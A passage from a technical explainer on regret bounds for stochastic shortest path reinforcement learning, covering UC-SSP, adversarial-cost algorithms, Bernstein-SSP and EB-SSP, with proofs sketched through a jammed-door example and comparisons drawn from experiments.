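where $N$ is the number of visits (or 1 if there are none). With probability at least $1-\delta/3$, these sets contain the true model throughout learning. The agent then runs value iteration from zero, but in each update it minimises over the models in the confidence set as well as over the actions. It stops when no value changes by more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, which in phase 1 is at most $c_{\min}/2$. The result is a policy together with the optimistic model in which that policy looks good.

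The pivot horizon comes from this pair. Let $\tilde Q$ be the matrix of the policy's transition probabilities between non-goal states in the optimistic model. Row $s$ of $\tilde Q^n$ lists the probabilities of being in each non-goal state $n$ steps after starting in $s$. Its sum is therefore the probability that the agent has still not reached the goal. The norm $\|\tilde Q^n\|_\infty$ is the largest of these row sums, which belongs to the worst starting state. In episode $k$, phase 1 uses

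$$H = \min\big\{\, n > 1 : \|\tilde Q^{\,n-1}\|_\infty \le 1/\sqrt{k} \,\big\}.$$

The agent gives up once the policy would have a probability of at most $1/\sqrt{k}$ of taking this long under the optimistic model. Phase 2 uses the same formula, but replaces $k$ with $G$, the total number of phase-2 attempts so far.

If the optimistic model gives a policy a success probability of 0.2 per step, $\tilde Q$ is the number 0.8. In episode 100 the threshold is 0.1. Since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$ and $0.8^{11} \approx 0.086$, the smallest suitable $n-1$ is 11, and $H = 12$. In episode 10,000 the threshold is 0.01 and $H = 22$, so a hundredfold increase in the episode number adds only ten steps to $H$.

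Giving up on a good policy adds little to the expected cost. In the earlier choice between two actions, the slow one succeeds with probability 0.1 per step and has an expected total cost of 1, while the fast one has an expected total cost of 2. In episode 100, an agent that has learned these values switches to the fast action if the slow one has failed for 23 steps, which happens with probability $0.9^{23} \approx 0.09$. Switching adds 1 to the expected remaining cost, so the possibility of a switch adds about 0.09 to the expected cost of the episode. By episode 10,000, it adds less than 0.01.

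The horizon is very short for an agent that has no data. Suppose such an agent arrives at the jammed door and uses simple 95% upper bounds on the success probabilities instead of UC-SSP's own wider sets. In its most favourable model, waiting opens the door in one step at a cost of 0.1, so it chooses to wait in phase 1. The matrix $\tilde Q$ is 0 and the horizon takes its smallest value, 2. After two failed waits, phase 2 begins. The upper bound is now 0.78 for waiting and still 1 for trying, so the agent tries because that looks faster.

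Later episodes may also start with waiting, because it has such a low cost, but the failures accumulate across episodes. After about 150 of them, the upper bound for waiting is below 0.02, and trying looks less costly even at its true cost of 5. By then waiting has added about 15 to the total cost, in amounts small enough that each episode could still end.

### Why the total cost stays bounded

A pivot horizon exists only if the policy is proper in the optimistic model. Otherwise $\|\tilde Q^n\|_\infty$ might never fall to the threshold, and the agent would have no time limit. The properness test of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis rules this out. When value iteration stops, its output $\tilde v$ satisfies

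$$\tilde v(s) \;\ge\; c(s,\tilde\pi(s)) - \varepsilon + \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,\tilde\pi(s))\,\tilde v(s'),$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the chosen policy and $\tilde P$ the optimistic model. This is the test with every cost reduced by $\varepsilon$. The reduced costs are still at least $c_{\min}/2$, so $\tilde\pi$ is proper in the optimistic model, and its total reduced cost there is at most $\tilde v(s)$. Optimism ensures that $\tilde v(s) \le V^\star(s)$. Writing $c_{\max}$ for the largest cost of a single step, the expected number of steps in the optimistic model is then at most

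$$\frac{2V^\star(s)}{c_{\min}} \;\le\; \frac{2c_{\max}D}{c_{\min}}.$$

In the true model, the same policy may still be improper. The rest of the proof limits how much the agent pays for that. It splits the regret into

$$R_K \;\le\; W_K + c_{\max}\, T_{K,2}.$$

Here $W_K$ is the truncated regret (the total cost of the phase-1 attempts minus $K V^\star(s_{\text{init}})$), and $T_{K,2}$ is the number of steps in phase 2. Assigning a cost of $c_{\max}$ to each phase-2 step is crude, but it makes the second term depend only on how quickly the agent finishes.

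The truncated regret $W_K$ comes from bad luck and from errors in the optimistic model, either of which can push the agent's phase-1 cost above its prediction. Good and bad luck partly cancel, so their sum over $n$ steps grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. The model error at one step is at most $2\beta(s,a)\,c_{\max}D$. Since $\beta(s,a)$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits to $(s,a)$, the errors over $n$ steps add up to about $c_{\max} D S\sqrt{An}$. If $\Omega_K$ is the longest phase-1 horizon in the first $K$ episodes, phase 1 has at most $\Omega_K K$ steps in total, so $W_K$ grows no faster than $c_{\max}DS\sqrt{A\,\Omega_K K}$, up to logarithms.

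This argument requires the horizon $\Omega_K$ to be short. Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large value by the mean divided by that value, would allow horizons of order $\sqrt{K}$, and the truncated regret would then grow like $K^{3/4}$. Tarbouriech and colleagues get a far better bound by applying the inequality to high powers of the finishing time.

A simpler argument shows why the horizon is only logarithmic. If the expected time is at most $\lambda$ from every state, at least half of all attempts finish within $2\lambda$ steps. The same is true of the remaining ones over the next $2\lambda$ steps, and so on. The probability of being unfinished therefore halves every $2\lambda$ steps, and falls to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after about $\lambda \log_2 K$ of them. The paper's bound is

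$$\Omega_K \;\le\; \Big\lceil\, 6\,\frac{c_{\max}}{c_{\min}}\, D \log\big(2\sqrt{K}\big) \Big\rceil.$$

For the door and $K = 10{,}000$, this gives about 1,590 steps, compared with the 22 that UC-SSP would allow for trying. The bound has to cover policies that look low-cost but slow, because an action with a tenth of the cost per step can look worthwhile even if it takes ten times as long.

In the optimistic model, the phase-1 attempt of episode $k$ fails with probability at most $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the expected number of failures over $K$ episodes is at most $2\sqrt{K}$, or 200 in 10,000 episodes. More attempts fail in reality because the optimistic model is wrong, but by the same counting of model errors, the number of extra failures is at most about $S\sqrt{A\,\Omega_K K}$.

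All costs are 1 in phase 2, so the bound on an attempt's length no longer depends on the ratio $c_{\max}/c_{\min}$. If the agent makes $G$ attempts in this phase, each lasts at most about $6D\log(2\sqrt{G})$ steps. These attempts can fail too, but the number of failures grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{G}$. Once $G$ is large, most attempts must therefore succeed, and each success ends an episode. So $G$ is at most twice the number of failed phase-1 attempts, plus a term of order $S^2AD$. The time in phase 2 is then finite for every $K$, and so is the length of every episode.

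Together these bounds give the theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $K$,

$$R_K = \tilde O\!\left( c_{\max} D S \sqrt{\frac{c_{\max}}{c_{\min}}\, A D K} \;+\; c_{\max} S^2 A D^2 \right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The cost ratio enters through the length of the horizon. A ratio of 10, as at the door, multiplies the leading term by about 3, and a ratio of 1,000 multiplies it by about 32. With $c_{\min} = 0$ the bound is infinite, and the paper offers a variant that adds a small cost to every step during planning. (Another variant allows for dead ends, provided that the agent can pay for a reset.)

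Equal costs allow a comparison with the bound for UCRL2, which grows like $(V^\star)^{3/2} D S\sqrt{AK}$. UC-SSP has the better bound whenever $V^\star$ is at least $D^{1/3}$, and it is better by a factor of $D$ if the start is also the worst state, so that $V^\star = D$.

### UC-SSP and UCRL2 in a gridworld

Both are upper bounds, so they do not show which algorithm is better in practice. Tarbouriech and colleagues compared the two on a grid of 3 by 4 cells, where the agent moves up, down, left or right. A move fails with probability 0.05 and then goes in one of the other three directions. An agent that moves against a wall stays where it is, so a policy can be improper by pushing against a wall forever. Every step costs 1, and the best policy needs 5.3 steps on average. They ran each algorithm for 3,000 episodes, averaged the results over 200 runs, and dropped the constants from the confidence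 sets.

Both algorithms' regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes, but UCRL2 had higher regret and needed more steps to complete 2,000 episodes. The time UC-SSP spent in phase 2 quickly fell to zero. UCRL2 often reached the goal several times within one epoch and kept the same mediocre policy throughout. The paper suggests that UC-SSP did better because it plans more often.

A second comparison gives more direct evidence about the stopping rule. Cohen and colleagues proposed an algorithm that keeps the doubling rule but plans for total cost, as an SSP requires. UC-SSP beat this algorithm on the same grid when both used tighter, variance-based confidence sets. With its epochs also ended at the pivot horizon, Cohen and colleagues' algorithm performed about as well as UC-SSP. The difference therefore came from the time limit, not the planning objective, which is the same for both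 methods when costs are equal. However, the grid has only a dozen cells and little randomness, so the result is weak evidence about larger problems.

Another experiment tested the effect of $c_{\min}$ by making one cell a sand pit with a cost of 1 per step and lowering the cost everywhere else from 0.5 to 0.001. The regret, divided by the optimal cost, rose as the other costs fell, which the paper presents as support for the theorem. The support is weak because the optimal cost fell from 2.66 to 0.02 while a step into the sand still cost 1. Each such mistake therefore counted over a hundred times more in the normalised regret, regardless of any change in the horizon.

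### Costs that change from one episode to the next

UC-SSP assumes that costs stay the same. In the adversarial version of the problem, the transition model is fixed, but an opponent may choose new costs for every episode, much as a driver who takes the same route every day meets different traffic. The agent learns an episode's costs only after it reaches the goal. Its regret is its total cost minus that of the single proper policy that would have been best over all $K$ episodes.

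Optimism alone is not enough, because past costs may not predict future ones and an opponent can exploit an agent that chooses its actions deterministically. *Adversarial Stochastic Shortest Path* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) gave the first algorithms for this problem. In these algorithms, the agent chooses an occupancy measure $q$, which lists the expected number of times it will take each action in each state during an episode. The episode's expected cost is then $\sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,c_k(s,a)$, and its expected length is $\sum_{s,a} q(s,a)$.

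At the door, any policy that finishes in finite expected time has $q(\text{try}) = 5$, because getting through takes five tries on average. The agent can choose only how many waits to add. "Always wait" is excluded because it has no finite occupancy measure.

After each episode, the agent multiplies every $q(s,a)$ by $e^{-\eta c_k(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate, so high-cost actions lose weight. It then moves to the closest occupancy measure that is consistent with the transition model and has an expected length of at most $D/c_{\min}$. This limit is large enough to include the best policy. The procedure is called online mirror descent, a standard method for making decisions when costs change.

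A policy can meet a limit on expected length and still produce some extremely long episodes. Suppose $D = 5$ and $c_{\min} = 0.1$, so the limit is 50 steps. A policy might finish in one step with probability 0.999, and otherwise enter a corridor where it needs 40,000 steps on average. Its expected length is about 41 steps, which is within the limit. But over 1,000 episodes, the agent has a 63% chance of entering the corridor at least once.

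Rosenberg and Mansour therefore let the agent switch during the episode to the fast policy, which reaches the goal in the fewest expected steps from every state. The agent switches as soon as it enters a state from which its current policy would take at least $D/c_{\min}$ expected steps. Switching never raises the expected cost. Staying with the current policy would cost at least $D$ in expectation, because each step costs at least $c_{\min}$. The fast policy costs at most $D$ in expectation, because it takes at most $D$ expected steps and each costs at most 1. In the corridor, switching reduces the expected cost from at least 4,000 to at most 5.

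This agent can calculate the remaining time in advance if it knows the transition model, whereas UC-SSP has to wait and see whether a policy fails. Rosenberg and Mansour also give a version for unknown transitions, where the agent uses optimistic estimates of both the remaining time and the fast policy. Because these estimates can be wrong, the agent also replans when a count doubles and when it enters a state where it has tried some action too rarely.

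*Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path with Adversarial Costs and Known Transition* (Chen, Luo and Wei, 2020) uses elapsed time instead. In its algorithm for high-probability regret bounds, the agent follows its chosen policy up to a time limit of at least $8\,T_{\max}\ln K$ steps, where $T_{\max}$ is the expected time of the best policy from its worst state. If the agent has not reached the goal by then, it switches to the fast policy. The best policy itself would exceed the limit with probability at most $2/K^2$ per episode, so the agent loses almost nothing by switching. For the door and 10,000 episodes, the smallest such limit is 369 steps. With at least 95% probability, none of those episodes then needs more than 272 further steps under the fast policy.

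They also proved that, with known transitions, regret of order $\sqrt{DT_\star K}$ is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, where $T_\star$ is the best policy's expected time to reach the goal from the initial state. The bound depends on $T_\star$ because an opponent sets each action's cost once for the whole episode, so an agent that takes an action 50 times incurs the same high or low cost each time. If the cost were drawn at random for each use, high and low costs would partly cancel within the episode.

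An agent that does not know the transitions cannot compute the fast policy, so *Finding the Stochastic Shortest Path with Low Regret* (Chen and Luo, 2021) has the agent learn it. When the time limit expires, the agent switches to a second learning algorithm, the SSP method of Cohen and colleagues with a cost of 1 for every step. With those costs the fast policy is optimal, so low regret means reaching the goal almost as quickly as the fast policy does. UC-SSP's phase 2 uses the same idea, but with repeated attempts instead of a complete learning algorithm.

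The second algorithm makes mistakes while it learns, but they add only a fixed amount to the total. Chen and Luo allow $2D$ steps for each takeover, while the fast policy needs at most $D$. After $n$ takeovers, at least $Dn$ of the allowed steps are unused. The regret of the second algorithm grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, so the unused steps eventually offset it. This leaves a term of order $D^{3/2}S^2A$, which grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes. The method requires the agent to know $T_\star$ and $T_{\max}$, or upper bounds on them.

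Johnson and colleagues asked whether the problem becomes easier if only a few actions have a non-zero cost in a given episode, as when a few roads out of thousands are jammed. Let $M$ be the largest number of state-action pairs with a non-zero cost in any episode. When the transitions are known, their algorithm reduces a factor of $\sqrt{\log SA}$ in the earlier bounds to roughly $\sqrt{\log M}$ by changing how mirror descent measures the distance between occupancy measures. For a million pairs of which ten have a cost, that factor falls from 3.7 to 1.5. The algorithm limits the expected length of an episode in advance and never switches policies during it, so the main bound is for the expected regret, which does not rule out an occasional very long episode.

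The table shows how regret grows when the agent sees all costs at the end of each episode. It leaves out lower-order terms and, except in the last row, logarithms.

| Source | Transition model | When the agent switches | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and Mansour | known | expected remaining time reaches $D/c_{\min}$ | $\frac{D}{c_{\min}}\sqrt{K}$ |
| Rosenberg and Mansour | unknown | the same by estimate, or in a rarely tried state | $\frac{DS}{c_{\min}}\sqrt{AK}$ |
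| Chen and colleagues | known | after a fixed number of steps | $\sqrt{DT_\star K}$ |
| Chen and Luo | unknown | after a fixed number of steps | $\sqrt{S^2ADT_\star K}$ |
| Johnson and colleagues | known | never | $\sqrt{DT_\star K\log(MT_\star)}$ |

If the agent knows the transitions but sees only the costs of the actions it took, its regret grows like $\sqrt{DT_\star SAK}$, which Chen and colleagues prove is optimal up to logarithms. If the transitions are also unknown, Chen and Luo obtain a regret bound of order $\sqrt{S^3A^2DT_\star K}$.

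Sparse costs hardly help an agent that doesn't know the transitions. Johnson and colleagues prove that its regret can still be of order $D\sqrt{SAK}$ even if only one state-action pair ever has a cost. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, $\sqrt{SA}$ is 100, whereas $\sqrt{\log SA}$ is about 3. Most of the difficulty is then in learning which actions lead to the goal, which low-cost steps don't make easier.

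## Why does every episode end if the agent replans whenever it meets something unfamiliar?

UC-SSP interrupts a policy that has run for too long, whereas the algorithm of Cohen and colleagues (2020) interrupts a policy when the agent is about to take an action it has rarely tried. A policy reaches the goal at a reasonable cost if all the transition estimates behind it are accurate. If some are poor, the policy leads either to the goal or to an action with a poor estimate. The agent collects data each time it replans at such an action, so each action can cause only a limited number of interruptions.

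The paper turns this idea into two algorithms. The first has the simpler proof. The second, which later papers call Bernstein-SSP, has a better regret bound and replans far less often. Both algorithms' regret bounds assume that every step costs at least $c_{\min} > 0$.

### Known and unknown pairs

In the first algorithm, a state-action pair becomes known once the agent has tried it more than

$$5000\,S\left(\frac{B_\star}{c_{\min}}\right)^{2}\log\left(\frac{SA}{\delta}\cdot\frac{B_\star}{c_{\min}}\right)$$

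times, where $\delta$ is the failure probability that the designer accepts. Until then the pair is unknown. At the jammed door, with $B_\star = 5$, $c_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the part before the logarithm is 12.5 million and the logarithm is 7.6, so an action becomes known after about 95 million uses. (The paper assumes at least two non-goal states, so the one-state door is only an illustration.)

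The agent follows an optimistic policy until it reaches the goal or a state where the policy's next action is unknown. It then updates its estimates and computes a new policy. The new policy may choose the same unknown action in that state or a different one. The steps between two consecutive updates form an interval. Only the first action of an interval can be unknown, because the interval ends before the agent takes another unknown action.

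The distinction is older than SSP learning. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes it in R-max, which treats every unknown action as if it led to the best imaginable state. The policy R-max computes is either near-optimal in the real environment or leads to something unknown. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) still relies on this argument for discounted problems, where a policy that is not near-optimal has some minimum chance of reaching something unknown within a fixed number of steps. An SSP has no such fixed number of steps, so Cohen and colleagues had to prove that the agent reaches the goal or an unknown pair within a limited cost.

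### Why an interval cannot cost much

Their central lemma states that, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the cost of interval $m$ is at most

$$24\,B_\star \log\frac{4m}{\delta}$$

for all $m$ at once. At the door this allows a cost of 526 in the first interval and about 2,180 in the millionth.

The proof first bounds the planned cost $\tilde V(s)$, which is the lowest cost over all policies and all models in the confidence set. The confidence sets have the same form as UC-SSP's, with a width of $5\sqrt{S\log(SAN/\delta)/N}$ for a state-action pair tried $N$ times. With probability at least $1-\delta/4$, these sets contain the true model in every interval, in which case $\tilde V(s) \le V^\star(s) \le B_\star$.

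Suppose next that every pair is known. After that many visits, the optimistic probabilities $\tilde P$ and the true ones $P$ both lie within $c(s,a)/(4B_\star)$ of the observed frequencies, so they differ from each other by at most $c(s,a)/(2B_\star)$. No planned cost exceeds $B_\star$. Replacing $\tilde P$ with $P$ therefore changes the predicted remaining cost by at most half the cost of the current step:

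$$\tilde V(s) \;=\; c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s') \;\ge\; \frac{c(s,a)}{2} + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s'),$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy takes in $s$. Multiplying both sides by 2 gives the properness test of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, with $J = 2\tilde V$ as the budget. The test now uses the true model, so the policy really is proper, and its true expected cost is at most $2\tilde V(s) \le 2B_\star$.

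At the door, the permitted difference for waiting is $0.1/(2 \cdot 5) = 0.01$. Once waiting is known, its chance of reaching the goal in the optimistic model is at most 1%. Waiting until the door opens then has a planned cost of at least 10, while trying has a planned cost of at most 5, so the agent tries. The same requirement makes the threshold proportional to $SB_\star^2/c_{\min}^2$ visits, because the width of the confidence set shrinks like $\sqrt{S/N}$ and has to fall below $c_{\min}/(4B_\star)$.

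In most intervals, though, some pairs are still unknown. The proof handles these intervals with a modified problem, in which the task also ends when the agent reaches a state where its policy would take an unknown action. Ending early can only lower the planned cost, so it is still at most $B_\star$. The policy uses only known pairs in the modified problem, so the previous step shows that, from any remaining state, the expected true cost of reaching either the goal or an unknown pair is at most $2B_\star$. The first action of the interval may itself be unknown, but its cost is at most $B_\star$ because it is part of a plan whose total cost is at most $B_\star$.

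The last step turns this expected cost into a high-probability limit. The halving argument behind UC-SSP's short horizon also applies to cost. The probability that the interval is still running falls by at least half with every $4B_\star$ of cost the agent incurs after the first action. With the first action included, the paper bounds the probability that an interval costs more than $r$ by $3e^{-r/(8B_\star)}$.

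For $r = 24B_\star\log(4m/\delta)$ this probability is less than $\delta/(16m^2)$, and the sum over all $m$ is less than $\delta/4$. Adding the $\delta/4$ for the confidence sets gives the lemma. The limit has to grow with $m$ because, over enough intervals, an agent would exceed any fixed limit by bad luck.

### From intervals to total steps

Every interval ends at the goal or at an unknown pair. The agent reaches the goal once per episode, and each of the $SA$ pairs becomes known once its visit count reaches a threshold. The number of intervals $M$ is therefore at most $K$ plus $SA$ times that threshold.

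Each step costs at least $c_{\min}$, so an interval that costs at most $24B_\star\log(4M/\delta)$ has at most $(24B_\star/c_{\min})\log(4M/\delta)$ steps. Multiplying the two limits bounds the total number of steps:

$$T = O\!\left(KL\,\frac{B_\star}{c_{\min}} \;+\; S^2A\,L^2\left(\frac{B_\star}{c_{\min}}\right)^{3}\right), \qquad L = \log\left(\frac{SAK}{\delta}\cdot\frac{B_\star}{c_{\min}}\right).$$

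This is finite for every $K$, so every episode ends. The first term is close to what an informed agent might need, since $T_\star$ can be as large as $B_\star/c_{\min}$. The second comes from visits to unknown pairs and grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

The regret has three sources. Each time the agent replans in the middle of an episode, its planned remaining cost can rise by up to $B_\star$. Good and bad luck over $T$ steps add about $B_\star\sqrt{T}$, and errors in the model add about $B_\star S\sqrt{AT}$. Since $T$ is roughly $KB_\star/c_{\min}$ when $K$ is large, the model errors dominate, and the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

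$$R_K = O\!\left(B_\star S L\,\sqrt{\frac{B_\star}{c_{\min}}\,AK} \;+\; B_\star S^2A\,L^{3/2}\left(\frac{B_\star}{c_{\min}}\right)^{2}\right).$$

The leading term has the same form as UC-SSP's, but with $B_\star$ in place of the SSP-diameter $D$, where $B_\star \le D$.

### What a threshold of 95 million visits means in practice

For a single episode at the door, the argument allows 190 million intervals of up to 28,000 steps each, or about 5 trillion steps. At one step per second, that is 170,000 years, which is too long for the bound to be useful as a deadline.

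The proof needs the threshold of 95 million visits to rule out a bad policy in any environment with these values of $B_\star$, $S$, $A$ and $c_{\min}$. An agent can reach the goal in every episode without that much training, while all its state-action pairs are still unknown.

The agent's behavior depends more on its confidence sets than on how often it replans. With simple 95% bounds, an optimistic agent at the door switched from waiting to trying after 29 waits. With the algorithm's own sets, it takes about 35,000 waits, at a cost of 3,500, which is 700 times an informed agent's expected cost for the whole episode. The agent already replans after every wait, so faster replanning would not help. The delay comes from the width of the sets, which have to hold for all state-action pairs at all times.

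With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, every episode ends, in any SSP with positive costs and however misleading the early data are. Problems with a small $c_{\min}$ or a large $B_\star$ are hard for this method, because halving $c_{\min}$ or doubling $B_\star$ at least quadruples the threshold. The guarantee also requires the agent to have a valid upper bound on $B_\star$, or a procedure for finding one.

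### Bernstein-SSP

The second algorithm has no visit threshold. The agent replans when one of its counts doubles, as in UCRL2, and it doesn't need to know $B_\star$. The distinction between known and unknown pairs appears only in the proof.

Planning is also simpler. The first algorithm searches over all the models in the confidence set, whereas Bernstein-SSP writes the optimistic model down directly. Let $\bar P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the observed frequency of a transition, and let $w = \log(SAN/\delta)/N$. For every non-goal state $s'$, the agent sets

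$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) = \max\Big\{\bar P(s' \mid s,a) - 28w - 4\sqrt{\bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,w},\; 0\Big\},$$

which is the lowest value that the data plausibly allow, and gives all the remaining probability to the goal. Nothing is cheaper than being at the goal, so this is the most favourable choice for every policy at once. The agent then solves one ordinary planning problem.

We can also use the properness test to prove that this model is optimistic. If the confidence ranges hold, every probability of moving to a non-goal state is no larger in the optimistic model than in the true one. For any proper policy, the true cost-to-go is therefore a sufficient budget in the optimistic model, so the policy's planned cost cannot exceed its true cost. The best proper policy thus has a planned cost of at most $B_\star$.

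The formula uses Bernstein's inequality, which takes variance into account, whereas the first algorithm uses Hoeffding-type sets, whose width does not depend on the frequencies. A rare transition has a small variance, so its range is narrow. With two states, two actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and a million visits, the formula subtracts 0.013 from a frequency of 0.5 but only 0.002 from a frequency of 0.01. For a transition the agent has never seen, the margin of error is 0.0005.

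This hardly helps at the door, where waiting leads back to the same state every time. An agent that starts by waiting does so 32,768 times before it switches to trying, compared with about 35,000 times under the first algorithm. But it replans only 16 times in that period, instead of after every step.

Experiments also show the reduction in computation. Chen and colleagues (2021) ran several SSP algorithms for 3,000 episodes in a small random environment. Bernstein-SSP used about one-fiftieth as much computing time as UC-SSP, which computes a new policy in every episode.

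### How a bound on total cost rules out endless episodes

The proof for the first algorithm shows directly that a policy is proper once all pairs are known, while for Bernstein-SSP, Cohen and colleagues argue from the total cost.

The analysis again divides the run into intervals, but the algorithm does not use them. An interval now ends when its cost reaches $B_\star$, when the agent reaches an unknown pair, or when the episode or the epoch ends. Since no planned action costs more than $B_\star$, an interval costs at most $2B_\star$.

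Let $C$ be the agent's total cost after $M$ intervals, at some moment when it has not yet completed $K$ episodes. Without constants, logarithms and several other factors, the proof shows that

$$C \;\le\; K V^\star + B_\star\sqrt{M},$$

with $V^\star$ short for $V^\star(s_{\text{init}})$. The first term is what the best policy would pay for $K$ episodes in expectation, and the second covers luck and model errors. Most intervals cost at least $B_\star$, so $M$ is roughly at most $C/B_\star$. Substituting this gives

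$$C \;\le\; K V^\star + \sqrt{B_\star C}.$$

The unknown total $C$ is on both sides, but on the right it grows only as a square root, so a large $C$ violates the inequality. For 100 episodes at the door, $KV^\star = 500$ and $B_\star = 5$. A total cost of 10,000 is impossible, because the right-hand side would be only 724. To find the largest possible value, write $x = \sqrt{C}$. Then $x^2 - \sqrt5\,x - 500 \le 0$, which gives

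$$x \le \frac{\sqrt5 + \sqrt{2005}}{2} \approx 23.5, \qquad C \le 553.$$

This limit applies at every moment before the hundredth episode ends. If an episode went on forever, each step would cost at least $c_{\min}$, so the total cost would eventually exceed the limit. The agent therefore completes all 100 episodes, and we can prove this without identifying which policies were improper.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that, after some point, the algorithm produces only proper policies. The inequality supports the slightly weaker claim that no improper policy can keep the agent from the goal forever. A policy might remain improper because of what it does in a state the agent no longer visits.

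The figure of 553 illustrates the argument but is not a real guarantee for the door. In the full proof, the square-root term also has factors of $S\sqrt{A}$, a logarithm and a constant of 614. With the logarithm set to just 10, these factors raise the limit from 553 to about 377 million. The proof also has to count intervals that end early, whether at the goal, at an unknown pair or when a count doubles. The total number of steps $T$ appears inside the logarithms too, but since $T \le C/c_{\min}$, the logarithms grow too slowly with $C$ to break the argument.

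### Why the smallest cost leaves the leading term

With all these factors restored, the theorem for Bernstein-SSP states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_K = O\!\left(B_\star S L\,\sqrt{AK} \;+\; B_\star S^2A\,L^2\,\sqrt{\frac{B_\star}{c_{\min}}}\right).$$

In the door example, the leading term is about $7\sqrt{K}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with $50\sqrt{K}$ for the first algorithm. In general, the leading term shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{B_\star/c_{\min}}$.

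*Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Rosenberg, 2022) explains that the second proof's smaller regret bound comes from a better estimate of variance. In both proofs, regret grows with the square root of the total variance of the predicted remaining cost. The first proof bounds the variance by $B_\star^2$ at every step, and there can be $KB_\star/c_{\min}$ steps, so small costs make the regret bound large. The second proof shows that the variances over a whole interval add up to at most $44B_\star^2$ in expectation, even though an interval can have $2B_\star/c_{\min}$ steps.

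For example, the slow action from the first section costs 0.1 per step and succeeds with probability 0.1, so the predicted remaining cost is 1 until the agent reaches the goal and 0 afterwards. The variance of that prediction is $0.1 \cdot 0.9 = 0.09$ per step, or 0.9 over the expected ten steps. The cruder method would count 1 per step, or 10 in total. If both the cost and the success probability were 0.001, the crude total would be 1,000, while the true total would still be just under 1.

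In the general proof, the surprise at each step is the predicted remaining cost in the state where the agent lands, minus the average prediction over all the states where it could have landed. Surprises at different steps are uncorrelated, so the expected square of their sum equals the sum of their variances. Over an interval, the sum of the surprises equals the cost incurred, plus the change in the prediction from beginning to end, plus the accumulated model error. The cost is at most $2B_\star$, the change is at most $B_\star$, and the model error is small because every state-action pair after the first is known. The square of the sum is therefore of order $B_\star^2$, however many steps the interval has.

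The lower-order term still depends on the smallest cost, $c_{\min}$, because the number of visits needed to make a pair known depends on it. That number is now proportional to $B_\star S/c_{\min}$ rather than $B_\star^2 S/c_{\min}^2$, and for the door it falls from 95 million to about 11 million. Ignoring logarithms, the leading term dominates once $K$ exceeds $B_\star S^2A/c_{\min}$, which is 100 episodes for the door. Because $c_{\min}$ no longer multiplies $K$, the agent can handle zero costs by raising them slightly and still have regret that grows like $\sqrt{K}$.

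The same paper proves that no learner can guarantee regret below the order of $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$, so Bernstein-SSP's regret is within a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ of optimal, up to logarithmic factors. Cohen and colleagues (2021) later removed the $\sqrt{S}$ factor with the ULCVI algorithm.

### Bernstein-SSP in experiments

Algorithms with better regret bounds have not always had lower regret in tests. *OPSRL-SSP* compares several algorithms on 20 random environments with 8 states and 2 actions. After 5,000 episodes, Bernstein-SSP had an average regret of 275. ULCVI had 940, although its bound has a better leading term, and UC-SSP had only 144 with the weakest bound of the three. The 95% margins are about 60 for Bernstein-SSP and UC-SSP and 376 for ULCVI, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance. *Online Learning for Stochastic Shortest Path Model via Posterior Sampling* (2021) also tested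 ULCVI and found no sign that it had learned anything after 80,000 episodes.

In these environments $B_\star$ was at most 5, so the leading term of Bernstein-SSP's bound could be as large as 4,000 before including constants and logarithms. However, the comparison in *OPSRL-SSP* used confidence ranges whose width was tuned for low regret, so the theorem does not cover that version of the algorithm. Someone who narrows the ranges to avoid 32,768 waits at the door also loses the proof that every episode ends, unless the narrower ranges still contain the true model.

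Variance-based ranges seem to help in practice. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) compares Hoeffding-type ranges with variance-based (Bernstein-type) ones in fixed-horizon problems with three states and three actions. The Hoeffding-type version only began to show sublinear regret at a million episodes, and the Bernstein-type versions did far better in every test. A tighter Bernstein-type formula reduced regret further, even though its bound is of the same order. This is more evidence that constants matter at this scale.

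The random environments in *OPSRL-SSP* don't test the guarantee that every episode ends, because every action in them has some chance of leading straight to the goal. Every policy is therefore proper, and even an agent that never replanned would finish every episode.

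## How can the agent plan when its own data show no way to the goal?

After three failed tries and some waiting at the jammed door, the agent's data contain no transition to the goal. Value iteration on the observed frequencies produces cost estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on without end, because each round adds the cost of one more wait. Value iteration normally stops once the estimates settle, so here it never returns a policy.

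UC-SSP and Bernstein-SSP avoid this by planning with confidence sets. If these sets contain the true model, the optimistic cost is at most $B_\star$. However, using them adds an extra factor of $\sqrt{S}$ to the regret, because a confidence set has to limit the prediction error for every possible assignment of remaining costs to states. The agent mainly needs accurate predictions for one assignment, the true $V^\star$, which takes less data.

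EB-SSP (Exploration Bonus for SSP; Tarbouriech et al., 2021) plans with the observed frequencies instead and subtracts a bonus from the cost of each action to make the plan optimistic. This removes the factor of $\sqrt{S}$, but the computation again never ends. With a bonus of 0.05, waiting costs 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the values still rise in every round.

### An imaginary trip to the goal

EB-SSP solves this by changing the transition model slightly. If the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times, and $\hat P$ denotes the observed frequencies, it plans with

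$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat P(s' \mid s,a) + \frac{\mathbf{1}[s'=g]}{n+1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[s'=g]$ is 1 if $s'$ is the goal and 0 otherwise. This amounts to adding one imaginary trip to the goal to the agent's records for every action. Three failures in three tries become one success in four, and an action that the agent has never taken leads straight to the goal.

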